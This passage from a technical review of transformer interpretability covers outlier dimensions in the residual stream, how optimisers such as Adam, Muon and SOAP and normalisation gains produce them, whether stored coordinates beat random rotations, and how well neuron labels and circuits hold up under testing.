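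In the table, "modified softmax" means a softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator. Ordinary attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, a head has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. The extra 1 lets the head give every token a weight close to zero.

| Optimiser | Normalisation gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared gain | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
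| RMSProp | One shared gain | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared gain | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One shared gain | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared gain | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared gain | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

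The first five rows are the best evidence that Adam's rescaling can cause outliers. SGD with momentum (which averages recent gradients) had a kurtosis of only 5 even though it reached a lower perplexity than Adam, so learning less doesn't explain why it avoids outliers. It trained for eight times as long as Adam, but OrthoAdam matched Adam's perplexity without the extra training.

The last three rows show that Adam is not the only cause of the outliers. OrthoAdam removed them only when the model also had a single shared gain and the modified softmax. The model trained with OrthoAdam and RMSNorm's usual gains had a higher kurtosis than the 230.4 that Kaul and colleagues measured for ordinary Adam in the same architecture.

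Outliers persisted when Elhage and colleagues removed the per-coordinate gains but kept Adam, and also when Kaul and colleagues changed Adam but kept the gains. These results are consistent because in each experiment the remaining cause was enough to produce outliers.

The effect of the softmax is harder to explain. Attention weights are the same in every basis, so it is not obvious why an ordinary softmax would lead to extreme values on an axis. The effect also depends on the architecture. In longer runs with an ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of tokens after the first from 141.5 to 20.2 in a GPT-2 model, but only from 170.0 to 169.5 in a Llama-2 model of similar size.

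With all three changes, the result held in a larger GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. The kurtosis of tokens after the first fell from 351.9 to 3.0, and perplexity changed only from 13.4 to 13.3.

### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

OrthoAdam runs Adam in randomly chosen axes instead of the stored ones. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, does not rescale individual entries. It splits the accumulated gradient matrix into *UΣV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain directions and *Σ* contains their strengths, and then sets all the nonzero strengths to about 1. The update is therefore close to *UV*ᵀ. If we rotate the stream so that the gradient of a writing matrix becomes *UΣV*ᵀ*R*, the update becomes *UV*ᵀ*R*, and the copies still match. In the two-weight example, Muon divides the gradient by its length, so (5, 0) gives (1, 0) and (3, 4) gives (0.6, 0.8). The same rotation relates the two updates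 as relates the two gradients.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They report excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), which is 0 in an arbitrary basis. With Adam, it was 1,818.56. Using Muon for everything except the embedding layers, which still used Adam, reduced it only to 1,575.12. When Muon trained the embeddings too, it was 361.35.

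Park and colleagues therefore changed two more parts of the model. They replaced the per-coordinate gains with a single gain. They kept Adam for the embeddings because Muon is slower there, but added a learned matrix between the embeddings and the stream that can spread extreme values over many coordinates. With only one of these changes, excess kurtosis remained high (66.69 for one and 703.23 for the other). With both, it fell to 0.04. The average benchmark score was almost the same as with Adam (41.4 against 41.5), and a model trained with the full method on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers.

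None of these changes affects the softmax, and the final model's heads still concentrated their attention on particular tokens. This makes it less likely that an ordinary softmax causes outliers by itself. Kaul and colleagues may have found an interaction with something specific to OrthoAdam or to their architectures.

The result for partial Muon training matters for released models because developers typically combine Muon with Adam for embeddings and biases, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the optimisers of 28 leading language models where developers had disclosed them, and all were variants of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Most of these models, including those trained with Muon, probably have outlier dimensions unless their developers took other precautions.

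Changing the optimiser after pre-training has much less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon on eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. This is unsurprising if the outliers form during pre-training, since an optimiser that treats all bases alike does not particularly tend to remove existing ones.

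SOAP provides a separate test. The optimiser Shampoo uses the gradients to find a basis for each weight matrix, and SOAP runs AdamW in that basis before rotating the update back. Like OrthoAdam, SOAP moves the rescaling to other axes, but it chooses them from the training data. When He and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary LayerNorm, using SOAP instead of AdamW reduced their version of kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Running AdaFactor, another optimiser that rescales each weight separately, in Shampoo's basis also reduced outliers.

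But changing the architecture can be just as effective. He and colleagues also built a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers and trained it with AdamW. At 7 billion parameters, its kurtosis stayed below 10, with no loss of performance. They concluded that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation before each block and optimisers that rescale every weight separately. This explanation fits the evidence better than one based on Adam alone.

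### Inserting a rotation between layers

Elhage and colleagues rotated the vectors at every read and every write in their two models with built-in rotations. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) instead inserted a single fixed rotation halfway through a 12-layer model with 768 coordinates and did not reverse it. The second half received all of the first half's output in a different basis and had to learn to use it.

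Oskin studied where a transformer computes its answer. In ordinary models, the states in early and middle layers are nearly at right angles to the final prediction when both are converted to logits. He added a penalty to the loss that pushed the states toward a right angle throughout the first six layers and toward alignment with the prediction in the last six. With the penalty alone, only two of eight training runs finished, and one of those produced a barely usable model. When he also inserted a random rotation between the two halves, seven of eight runs produced good models. Their average perplexity was 19.3, compared with 19.2 for ordinary training.

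He also tried a simpler rotation that turns each pair of neighbouring coordinates (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). This only reorders coordinates and reverses some signs, so every axis remains an axis. All nine runs with this rotation succeeded, compared with five of nine ordinary runs, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that rotation doesn't reduce quality, because 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached about the same level.

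These results agree with those of Elhage and colleagues. A model can learn equally well when its two halves use unrelated bases, even with AdamW as the optimiser. Oskin describes the choice of basis in the first half as free, and he showed that a suitable penalty can make a model adopt a basis drawn at random in advance.

But this does not show that ordinary training treats the stored axes like any others. Oskin mainly measures angles and the effective number of dimensions in use. Rotation changes neither, so these measurements cannot detect outlier coordinates. He also found that two ordinary models with different starting weights arranged their concepts in apparently unrelated bases. That would happen if the bases were arbitrary, but also if each model gave every concept its own axis and the two models assigned the axes in different orders.

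### From an unusual axis to a label

These experiments all change how a model learns and then measure the size or arrangement of its values. They can show why a coordinate is unusual, but they don't test whether a label such as "animals" fits it.

Outlier dimensions may represent something meaningful even if the optimiser causes them. Kaul and colleagues suggest that they are an artefact of the optimiser and represent nothing meaningful, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. But a coordinate can be large on every input and still vary in a way that later layers use, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links outlier dimensions to the prediction of frequent words. Adam could explain why a function ends up on one axis without explaining why the model has that function. A model trained without outliers might favour frequent words just as strongly, through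 a direction spread over all its coordinates, and someone who labelled those coordinates one at a time would probably miss that direction.

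## Whether coordinates of trained models carry more than random directions

The training experiments explain why a few coordinates take extreme values. Most coordinates look ordinary, but they could still carry more information about a text than random directions do. De Varda and colleagues tested this in 12 language models and found that coordinates had a small advantage almost everywhere they looked. Another preprint from the same year compared nine copies of one model and concluded that their coordinates differ by a completely random rotation. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the second study's main measurement cannot detect the kind of agreement the first found.

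### Matching axes with targets

De Varda and colleagues compare axes with a target, which is anything that assigns one number to each input, such as a rating of how pleasant a word is, the activity at one point in a reader's brain, or a coordinate of another model. They use one part of the inputs to find the axis whose values correlate most strongly with the target, ignoring the sign. They then measure that axis's correlation with the target on held-out inputs, because the best of several hundred axes will always match a target partly by luck.

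Next, they rotate the model's states at random and repeat the search. The distances between states stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the choice of axes.

Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates. One tracks whether a word names an animal, the other tracks whether it is plural, and the two vary independently and by equal amounts. The first coordinate has a correlation of 1 with the target "animal". After a rotation by 45 degrees, each axis is an equal mixture of the two properties, and the best correlation with "animal" falls to 0.71. If the target were such a mixture, the rotated axes would correlate better with it than the original ones. In a model with no special axes, neither set would correlate better on average.

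De Varda and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for the rotation with the highest score. This shows how far the stored coordinates are from the best possible axes, as well as from random ones.

The 12 models include four sizes of GPT-2, small versions of LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia, and three sizes of Mamba, which uses no attention. None has more than about 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average correlation in the stored basis minus the average after a random rotation.

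| Target | Advantage of stored coordinates | Comparisons with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of other models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 model pairs |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
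| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The category task contrasts phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" with "caterpillars, and other gems". It is the closest of these targets to a label like "animals".

The advantage of stored coordinates over randomly rotated ones is small but very consistent. De Varda and colleagues checked each of the eight targets at four depths and found a positive advantage in all 32 cases, 28 of them statistically significant. The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the stored coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variance, so even a coordinate's best match in another model predicts little about it. Two Pythia models that differed only in their training seed had a somewhat higher correlation, 0.30, which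 fell about as much after rotation as it did for the other pairs.

The brain correlations were even lower, partly because brain scans are noisy. They fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. Even the most reliable brain locations had average correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131 with their own responses when the same person read the same sentences in another session. The second brain result became marginal when matches had to correlate positively both in the search and on new sentences, rather than in either direction. De Varda and colleagues attribute this to an unusual pattern in the largest GPT-2 model.

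Outlier dimensions could distort the comparison. If one of 1,000 coordinates has 400 times the variance of each of the others, it accounts for 29% of the total. A random rotation spreads that variance over every axis, which could make all the rotated axes match anything else less closely. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence and certain final tokens, whose states were far larger than the rest and inflated the results. They also rescaled each coordinate to the same variance, apparently before rotating. The size of the outliers is therefore unlikely to explain all of the original coordinates' advantage over the rotated ones.

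### How far the coordinates are from the best axes

The best rotation did much better than the stored coordinates on the language properties. It reached average correlations of about 0.6 for category membership and both kinds of rating, 0.68 for word endings and 0.78 for grammar. The gap was smaller for the brain responses. When the researchers used all the language-responsive locations instead of only the most reliable ones, the first experiment gave 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for stored coordinates and 0.057 for the best rotation, which puts the stored coordinates about a third of the way from random to best.

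De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor ideal.

A single rotation fitted to all the language tasks together scored about as well as a separate rotation for each task. This shows that the properties in these tasks have good directions, and that most of those directions do not lie along stored axes. It does not show that every model has a hidden basis in which each axis has a meaning. The tasks contain only 23 properties, counting each kind of rating separately, while the smallest models have 768 coordinates, so a rotation can give each property an axis close to its best direction and leave the remaining axes without any interpretation.

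### When the advantage appears

De Varda and colleagues also followed five sizes of Pythia through training. At each of 29 checkpoints, they compared two models of the same size that had started from different random weights and been trained on the data in different orders. Before training, the advantage of the stored coordinates averaged 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero. By the end, it had reached 0.014. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

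Most of the effect therefore comes from training, and little from the architecture. One proposed explanation is that some coordinates inherit the behaviour of MLP neurons, which can resemble each other across models because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. This could happen if a coordinate receives most of its input from a few such neurons. Adam might encourage this because it rescales the update to each output weight separately. Nobody has yet tested whether the coordinates that recur across models are the ones that receive most of their input from a few such neurons.

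### A coordinate can be special without having one meaning

De Varda and colleagues point out that their test measures whether a coordinate carries more information about a target than a random direction does, not whether it represents only that target. Suppose coordinate 847 has a correlation of 0.35 with animal words and the best random axis has 0.30. The coordinate does better than chance, but animal words account for only about 12% of its variance. It may respond just as strongly to plurals or to the end of a sentence, and the label "animals" would leave that out.

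The test starts from a property and picks the best match among hundreds or thousands of coordinates, whereas someone who labels coordinates usually starts with a coordinate and looks for a property. Finding that some coordinate matches "animal" slightly better than any random axis therefore doesn't show that a given coordinate, such as 847, matches any property well.

In a second analysis from the same study, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts each property from all the coordinates at once, then measured the kurtosis of its weights. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the stored basis than after random rotations. This suggests that a small set of coordinates can predict a property better than a small set of random axes could. But later layers of the model may not read the coordinates that the regression relies on. The study also did not test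 whether this concentration reduces interference between features, as de Varda and colleagues suggest it may.

The matching test comes from a 2026 study by Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues, who used it on vision and hearing networks and on the brain's sensory areas. Khosla also helped supervise the language study. According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes in those systems also beat random rotations, but they came much closer to the best rotation than the axes of language models do. They suggest that language may require more reuse because the same state has to support grammar, word meaning and the wider context at once. The language areas of the human brain also seem to mix these functions.

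Architecture may explain part of the difference. Convolutional vision networks normally apply a function such as ReLU to each unit, so their axes are special even before training, unlike those of the residual stream. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models would help separate the two explanations.

### Nine copies of one model

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, which has 512 coordinates. The versions share an architecture, but each came from a separate training run.

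McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the states of one version. An SAE approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder chooses the directions and their strengths, and its decoder adds them up. The explained variance is 1 if the sums reproduce the states perfectly and 0 if they do no better than always giving the average state.

When McCann applied this SAE to the other versions, the mean explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across depths and was negative from the middle of the model onward. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the states of two versions. After this rotation, the same SAE's explained variance was 0.85 to 0.99.

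A single rotation therefore captures much of the difference between two copies. But a high explained variance is weak evidence that they contain the same features. McCann also studied a tiny transformer trained to track brackets, where the SAE's explained variance after rotation was 0.976 to 0.990. On random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states, it was 0.94 to 0.98. Aligning the mean and covariance can apparently produce most of the score.

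A better check is whether each dictionary direction is active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation between these activity patterns from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, but much of the difference between the copies remained.

Another of McCann's measurements fits poorly with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each version and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. McCann interprets this as the decoders agreeing while the encoders read from rotated bases. But a decoder must reconstruct states in its own model's basis, so a random rotation should separate the decoder directions too. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The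 measured cosines could be high because the SAEs started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved during training, in which case they would not be evidence about the models.

### What the rotation statistics can detect

McCann makes the stronger claim that the fitted rotation *R* looks like a uniform random draw from all possible rotations. If so, two copies would be no more alike along their stored axes than along random ones, which would contradict de Varda and colleagues.

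The first piece of evidence is the distance between *R* and the identity matrix *I*. For a stream with *d* coordinates:

|*R* − *I*|² = 2*d* − 2 × (sum of the diagonal entries of *R*)

The diagonal entries of a random rotation nearly cancel, so the distance should be close to √1024 = 32.00. McCann's average over 56 comparisons was 31.99.

But the diagonal compares each coordinate only with the one at the same position in the other model. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to hold the same information at the same position, since the architecture treats all positions alike. Suppose every coordinate had an exact match in the other model, but usually at a different position. *R* would then be a reordering, and its diagonal would be 1 for each coordinate that stayed in place and 0 for the rest. A random reordering leaves one coordinate in place on average, and in that case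 the distance is √1022, or about 31.97.

That is well within the range McCann observed, with the middle 80% of distances between 31.94 and 32.03. A distance above 32.00 requires the diagonal entries to have a negative sum, which a reordering can also produce if it reverses some signs. The distance from the identity therefore does not distinguish a random rotation from coordinates that match perfectly but are in a different order.

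McCann's second test uses the eigenvalues of *R*, which describe the angles by which *R* turns different planes. In a random rotation of this size, the angles are spread almost evenly around the circle, and McCann found no detectable difference from that pattern. This test can rule out some very orderly rotations that also have a distance of 32.00. For example, the angles are far from evenly spread in a rotation that turns every pair of neighbouring coordinates by exactly 90 degrees.

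However, the eigenvalue test would not rule out a reordering either. A reordering consists of cycles, in which the first coordinate moves to the second's position, the second moves to the third's, and so on until the last moves to the first's. The eigenvalue angles of each cycle are evenly spaced. A typical reordering of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles, and its angles deviate from an even spread by only about one percentage point. With McCann's sample sizes, the test could only detect a deviation of about two percentage points or more.

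The third check is the most informative because it uses the individual entries of *R*. McCann searched for the reordering closest to *R* and found it was still 29.6 away. If each coordinate had an exact partner, this distance would be 0. Even if half the partners had opposite signs, it would be at most about 23. So the two models' coordinates are not simply the same coordinates in a different order.

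This does not rule out partial agreement. A distance of 29.6 means that the 512 entries picked out by the best reordering average about 0.144, where a perfect match would give 1. McCann attributes this agreement to the search, which will always find a somewhat better reordering by chance, but reports no figure for random matrices. In a random 512-dimensional rotation, the largest entry in a row averages about 0.135, so the entries picked out by even the best reordering would average at most about that much.

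McCann's matrices may therefore be slightly closer to a reordering than expected by chance. About five perfectly matched coordinates would be enough to explain the difference, but chance could account for nearly all of it if the search also allowed sign changes. A more direct test would compare the full distribution of the entries of *R* with that of random rotations, since a few unusually large entries would reveal matching coordinates.

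### Whether the two studies conflict

The training experiment by de Varda and colleagues included pairs of Pythia models with 70 million parameters, the size that McCann used. By the end of training, the stored coordinates had an advantage of between 0.009 and 0.017 at all five model sizes. A rotation that is almost random but matches some coordinates slightly better than chance could produce both this advantage and McCann's statistics.

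The results conflict only if one accepts McCann's conclusion that the rotation is uniformly random. The matching test is better evidence on that point because it allows partners to be in any position and have either sign, checks them on new text, and compares the result with actual random rotations.

McCann's results are more useful for judging whether a finding about one copy of a model applies to another. A label on coordinate 847 in one Pythia model gives no reason to expect anything similar at coordinate 847 in another. A researcher first has to find the corresponding direction, which will usually involve many coordinates.

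Coordinates can also change within a training run. McCann compared one Pythia model at steps 3,000 and 143,000. At one middle layer, the fitted rotation was 16.81 from the identity, which means its diagonal entries averaged about 0.72. The diagonal is meaningful here because the positions share a history, and the coordinates had partly kept their roles. Even so, an SAE carried over from one checkpoint to the other had an explained variance of −0.86, which rose to 0.73 after rotation. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but it suggests that researchers should recheck labels after further training.

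### What outlier dimensions do

Small average differences can hide a few coordinates with a large effect. The evidence linking outlier dimensions to frequent words comes from *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025), a study of the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A coordinate counted as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 passages fell within the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer.

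By this definition, at most 38 of the several thousand coordinates in each model were outliers. The researchers set them all to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Different tokens predicted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 and 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 and 7,098 |
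| Llama 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 and 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 and 13,320 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 and 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 and 9,026 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 and 8,539 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 and 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. That comparison exaggerates how special the axes are, because outliers have much larger values than ordinary coordinates, so zeroing them removes more. But the kind of change is also informative. Zeroing the outliers in the first five models lowered accuracy but made predictions more varied, because the models predicted common words less often.

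The result was clearer in the opposite experiment, where Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions and zeroed the other 5,084 coordinates. The model then predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for about 15,000 of the 50,000 passages.

They then worked out how the outliers affect the logits. Each coordinate adds its own amount to a token's logit, so they could add up the contributions of any group of coordinates. Pythia's outliers add about 5 to the logit of "the", even where the model correctly predicts a different token. When the model predicts "States", for example, the other coordinates together add enough to the logit of "States" to outweigh what the outliers add to "the". The outliers favour common words by a nearly constant amount, and the other coordinates adjust the logits to fit the context.

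This is a much better basis for a label than a list of texts on which a coordinate is highest, because it describes an effect on the output that the researchers confirmed by changing the coordinates. But the label applies to the group, because the ablation removed all the outliers together, and individual outliers had very different correlations with word frequency, some positive and some negative.

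The outliers' function also varies between models. In OPT and Gemma, their contributions to the logits nearly cancelled, and removing the outliers made almost no difference. Stable LM lost accuracy without them but predicted fewer different tokens. Earlier research on BERT found the opposite effect, with the model predicting frequent words more often after outliers were removed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in the definition of an outlier may explain this. Researchers therefore can't infer what a coordinate does from its unusual size, and they have to test the label again in each model.

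These outliers also appear earlier in training than most of the agreement between coordinates that de Varda and colleagues measured. Pythia 12B had 22 outliers by step 3,000 and 38 by step 4,000, whereas the agreement in the smaller Pythia models grew most after step 30,000. The two effects may therefore have partly separate causes, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models differ in size.

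At step 500, Pythia 12B already predicted "the" and "and" too often, though it had only one outlier dimension. Only later in training did a few coordinates become important to its tendency to overpredict common words. Removing those coordinates lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points at step 3,000, but by 5.4 at step 64,000.

### Special directions that are not coordinates

A direction can be special without lying along a coordinate axis. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied the prediction direction, which is the unembedding vector of the token the model currently ranks highest, such as "Paris". Unlike a coordinate axis, this direction changes whenever the prediction does.

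Guda analysed 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The method first removes the part of each state that lies along the prediction direction. It then finds the few directions along which the rest of the state differs most between prompts, and then a second group with the next largest differences. The thousands of other dimensions form the remainder.

The first group was small in every model. On a set of 224 short questions, it had an effective size of about four dimensions in the ten instruction-tuned models, although their streams ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates. On more varied, open-ended prompts, the average rose to 13.6. The group's size showed no clear relationship with the number of coordinates in the stream.

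To test whether the groups affect the model's behaviour, Guda scrambled the directions within one group at every step while the model wrote a continuation. Scrambling the first group changed the text at token 1.17 on average, and 42.3% of the outputs became a different kind of response. When the second group was scrambled, the model still wrote several of its original tokens before the text changed, and the kind of response changed in only 8.8% of cases. Scrambling a random set of 12 dimensions didn't change the text until token 22.86 on average.

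These results show that some directions matter far more than random ones. It is less certain how much of this depends on the prediction direction. Guda reports that this direction is on average 84 to 87 degrees from the directions of greatest variation, but two random directions in thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular. Removing one nearly perpendicular direction should barely change the groups that the method finds next, so those groups may mostly reflect variance.

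Guda compared the method with one that ordered directions by variance alone, measuring how tightly the states cluster in each group. Ordering by variance reproduced 80% of the difference between groups on the short questions, but only 46% on the most varied prompts. This suggests the prediction direction adds something, but the two methods also divided the directions into groups differently. Repeating the analysis with a random direction removed instead of the prediction direction would isolate the prediction direction's effect.

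None of this makes the stored coordinates special. Rotating the whole model also rotates the unembedding vectors and the directions of greatest variation, so Guda's method would find the same structure in every rotated copy. A study that compares coordinates only with random directions could easily miss this, because a coordinate can be more informative than a random direction but much less informative than a direction chosen for its role in the model.

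## How well labels hold for coordinates, MLP neurons and learned directions

A coordinate can carry slightly more information than a random direction and still have no accurate label. Labelling a unit "animals" is a stronger claim, because anyone who knows the label should be able to predict the unit's value on text they haven't seen. The usual labelling procedure produces a plausible description for almost any unit, so the strength of the evidence for a label depends mostly on how researchers test it.

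### From top texts to a label

To label a unit, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of texts, record the unit's value at every token, and keep the texts where that value is highest. A person or a language model then reads these texts and describes what they have in common.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated both writing and testing explanations of neurons. As Oikarinen and Weng summarise the method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), GPT-4 read the five excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote an explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on five to ten new excerpts. This test is called simulation, and it is commonly scored by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models for the two steps, because a model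 that misunderstands a concept when writing the explanation may misunderstand it in the same way when predicting activations.

Detection is a simpler test. A judge reads the description and a mix of new texts, then decides which texts activate the unit. The result depends heavily on which texts are included.

### Why top texts mislead about a coordinate

Suppose a researcher runs 10 million texts through a model, and 1% of them are about animals. Coordinate 847 is normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 on the animal texts and 0 on the rest, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. About 26 texts will push the coordinate above 5, and roughly 23 of those will be about animals, so the researcher will naturally label the coordinate "animals".

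But whether a text is about animals explains only about 2% of the coordinate's variance. Most animal texts have unremarkable values, because their distribution overlaps a great deal with that of other texts. The small difference in means matters only at the extremes, where it makes a value above 5 about 800 times as likely for an animal text as for another text.

The label "animals" can therefore pass one test and fail another. In a detection test that mixes the 26 top texts with 26 random ones, a judge using the label would sort about 94% of them correctly. In a simulation test on ordinary texts, the values predicted from the label would have a correlation of only about 0.15 with the real values.

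This example also applies to units that don't lie along an axis. Even a random direction will have a higher mean on some kinds of text than on others. A large corpus contains thousands of kinds of text, so for most directions at least one kind probably dominates the top texts.

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect the top examples account for. They set each unit of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn. (A unit here is a channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the image.) For each of 50,000 test images, they recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss, then added up the absolute changes.

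| Images that activate the unit most | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 77.5% |

The top 100 images matter more than seven times as much as average images, but together they account for very little of the total. Popular labelling methods for vision networks used only the top 15 or top 100 images.

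A unit's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One unit in a late layer of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. For this unit, the explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

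These results come from a vision network, but coordinates of the residual stream probably have the same problem. No threshold sets a coordinate's lower values to zero before later blocks read it, so a label based on its highest values leaves out the moderate and negative values that also affect what those blocks compute.

### Random directions and changing datasets

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this problem in image classifiers long before anyone began to label language models automatically. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they compared the images that most activated single units with the images that had the highest dot products with random directions in the same layer. Both sets seemed to share recognisable properties, so the researchers concluded that single units were no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents. But they judged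 the images by eye and did not measure how well the descriptions fitted.

David Bau and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each concept, and counted a unit as a detector if the areas where it was most active overlapped enough with a concept's pixels. They then applied random rotations to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotated layer contained the same information, but its axes detected about 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

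The two results are compatible. Top images can look coherent for almost any direction, so measuring overlap with marked pixels is a stricter test than inspecting them. Bau and colleagues' result concerns a layer with a ReLU, so it doesn't show that coordinates of the residual stream have the same advantage.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), comes closer to that question because it studied coordinates of BERT's hidden states. The researchers collected the sentences with the highest values on a coordinate from several datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. The top sentences from one dataset often had a clear theme, but those from another dataset could have an equally clear, different theme for the same coordinate. The same happened with random directions. The researchers attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's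 states and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible sentences.

In the earlier example, if the corpus contained no animal texts, texts from another category would have the highest values on coordinate 847, and the researcher would give the coordinate a different label with the same confidence.

There is more reason to treat individual coordinates as special in BERT than in most newer models. BERT normalises the residual stream itself after each block, so its per-coordinate gains cannot simply be folded into the next matrix. Even so, the labels given to BERT's coordinates changed with the dataset.

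A researcher can also start from a property and rank coordinates by how well they predict it. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examined this method on the hidden states of two multilingual relatives of BERT, using grammatical properties such as number and gender. Earlier researchers had often used the same probe, a small classifier trained on the coordinates, both to rank them and to evaluate the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking, because a good probe can score well with a poor ranking. They also changed highly ranked coordinates to see whether the model's output changed, and found that the coordinates that best encoded a property were not always the ones the model used.

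### Circuits of MLP neurons

MLP neurons suit individual labels better than residual stream coordinates do, because a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether small sets of these neurons can account for a model's behaviour. They called such a set, with the connections between its neurons, a circuit.

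Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher logit than "is". The researchers measured the difference between the two logits in four types of sentence. For each type, they used 300 pairs of inputs to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average value over the dataset. If *m* is the average difference between the two logits, then:

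faithfulness = [*m*(circuit only) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)]

"Nothing" means that every unit has its average value. If the whole model favours the correct verb by 4 logits, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the model with nothing by 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also set the circuit's units to their average values and kept everything else. The same formula should then give a value close to 0. Otherwise, the circuit is missing units that can do the task without it. The researchers call this measure completeness, although a lower value is better.

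Arora and colleagues then chose the units with the highest estimated effects. They estimated each unit's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between two inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", by the sensitivity of the logit difference to that unit. They compared two ways of calculating the sensitivity. Integrated Gradients averages it over ten steps between the two inputs. RelP freezes the model's attention weights, normalisation factors and activation functions at their values for the current input, then calculates the sensitivity once. The final tests always used the original, unfrozen model.

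With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete. They used a tiny fraction of the model's neurons and were as sparse as circuits made from SAE features. MLP neurons also did well in two Gemma 2 models, and when the researchers chose the circuits without paired inputs.

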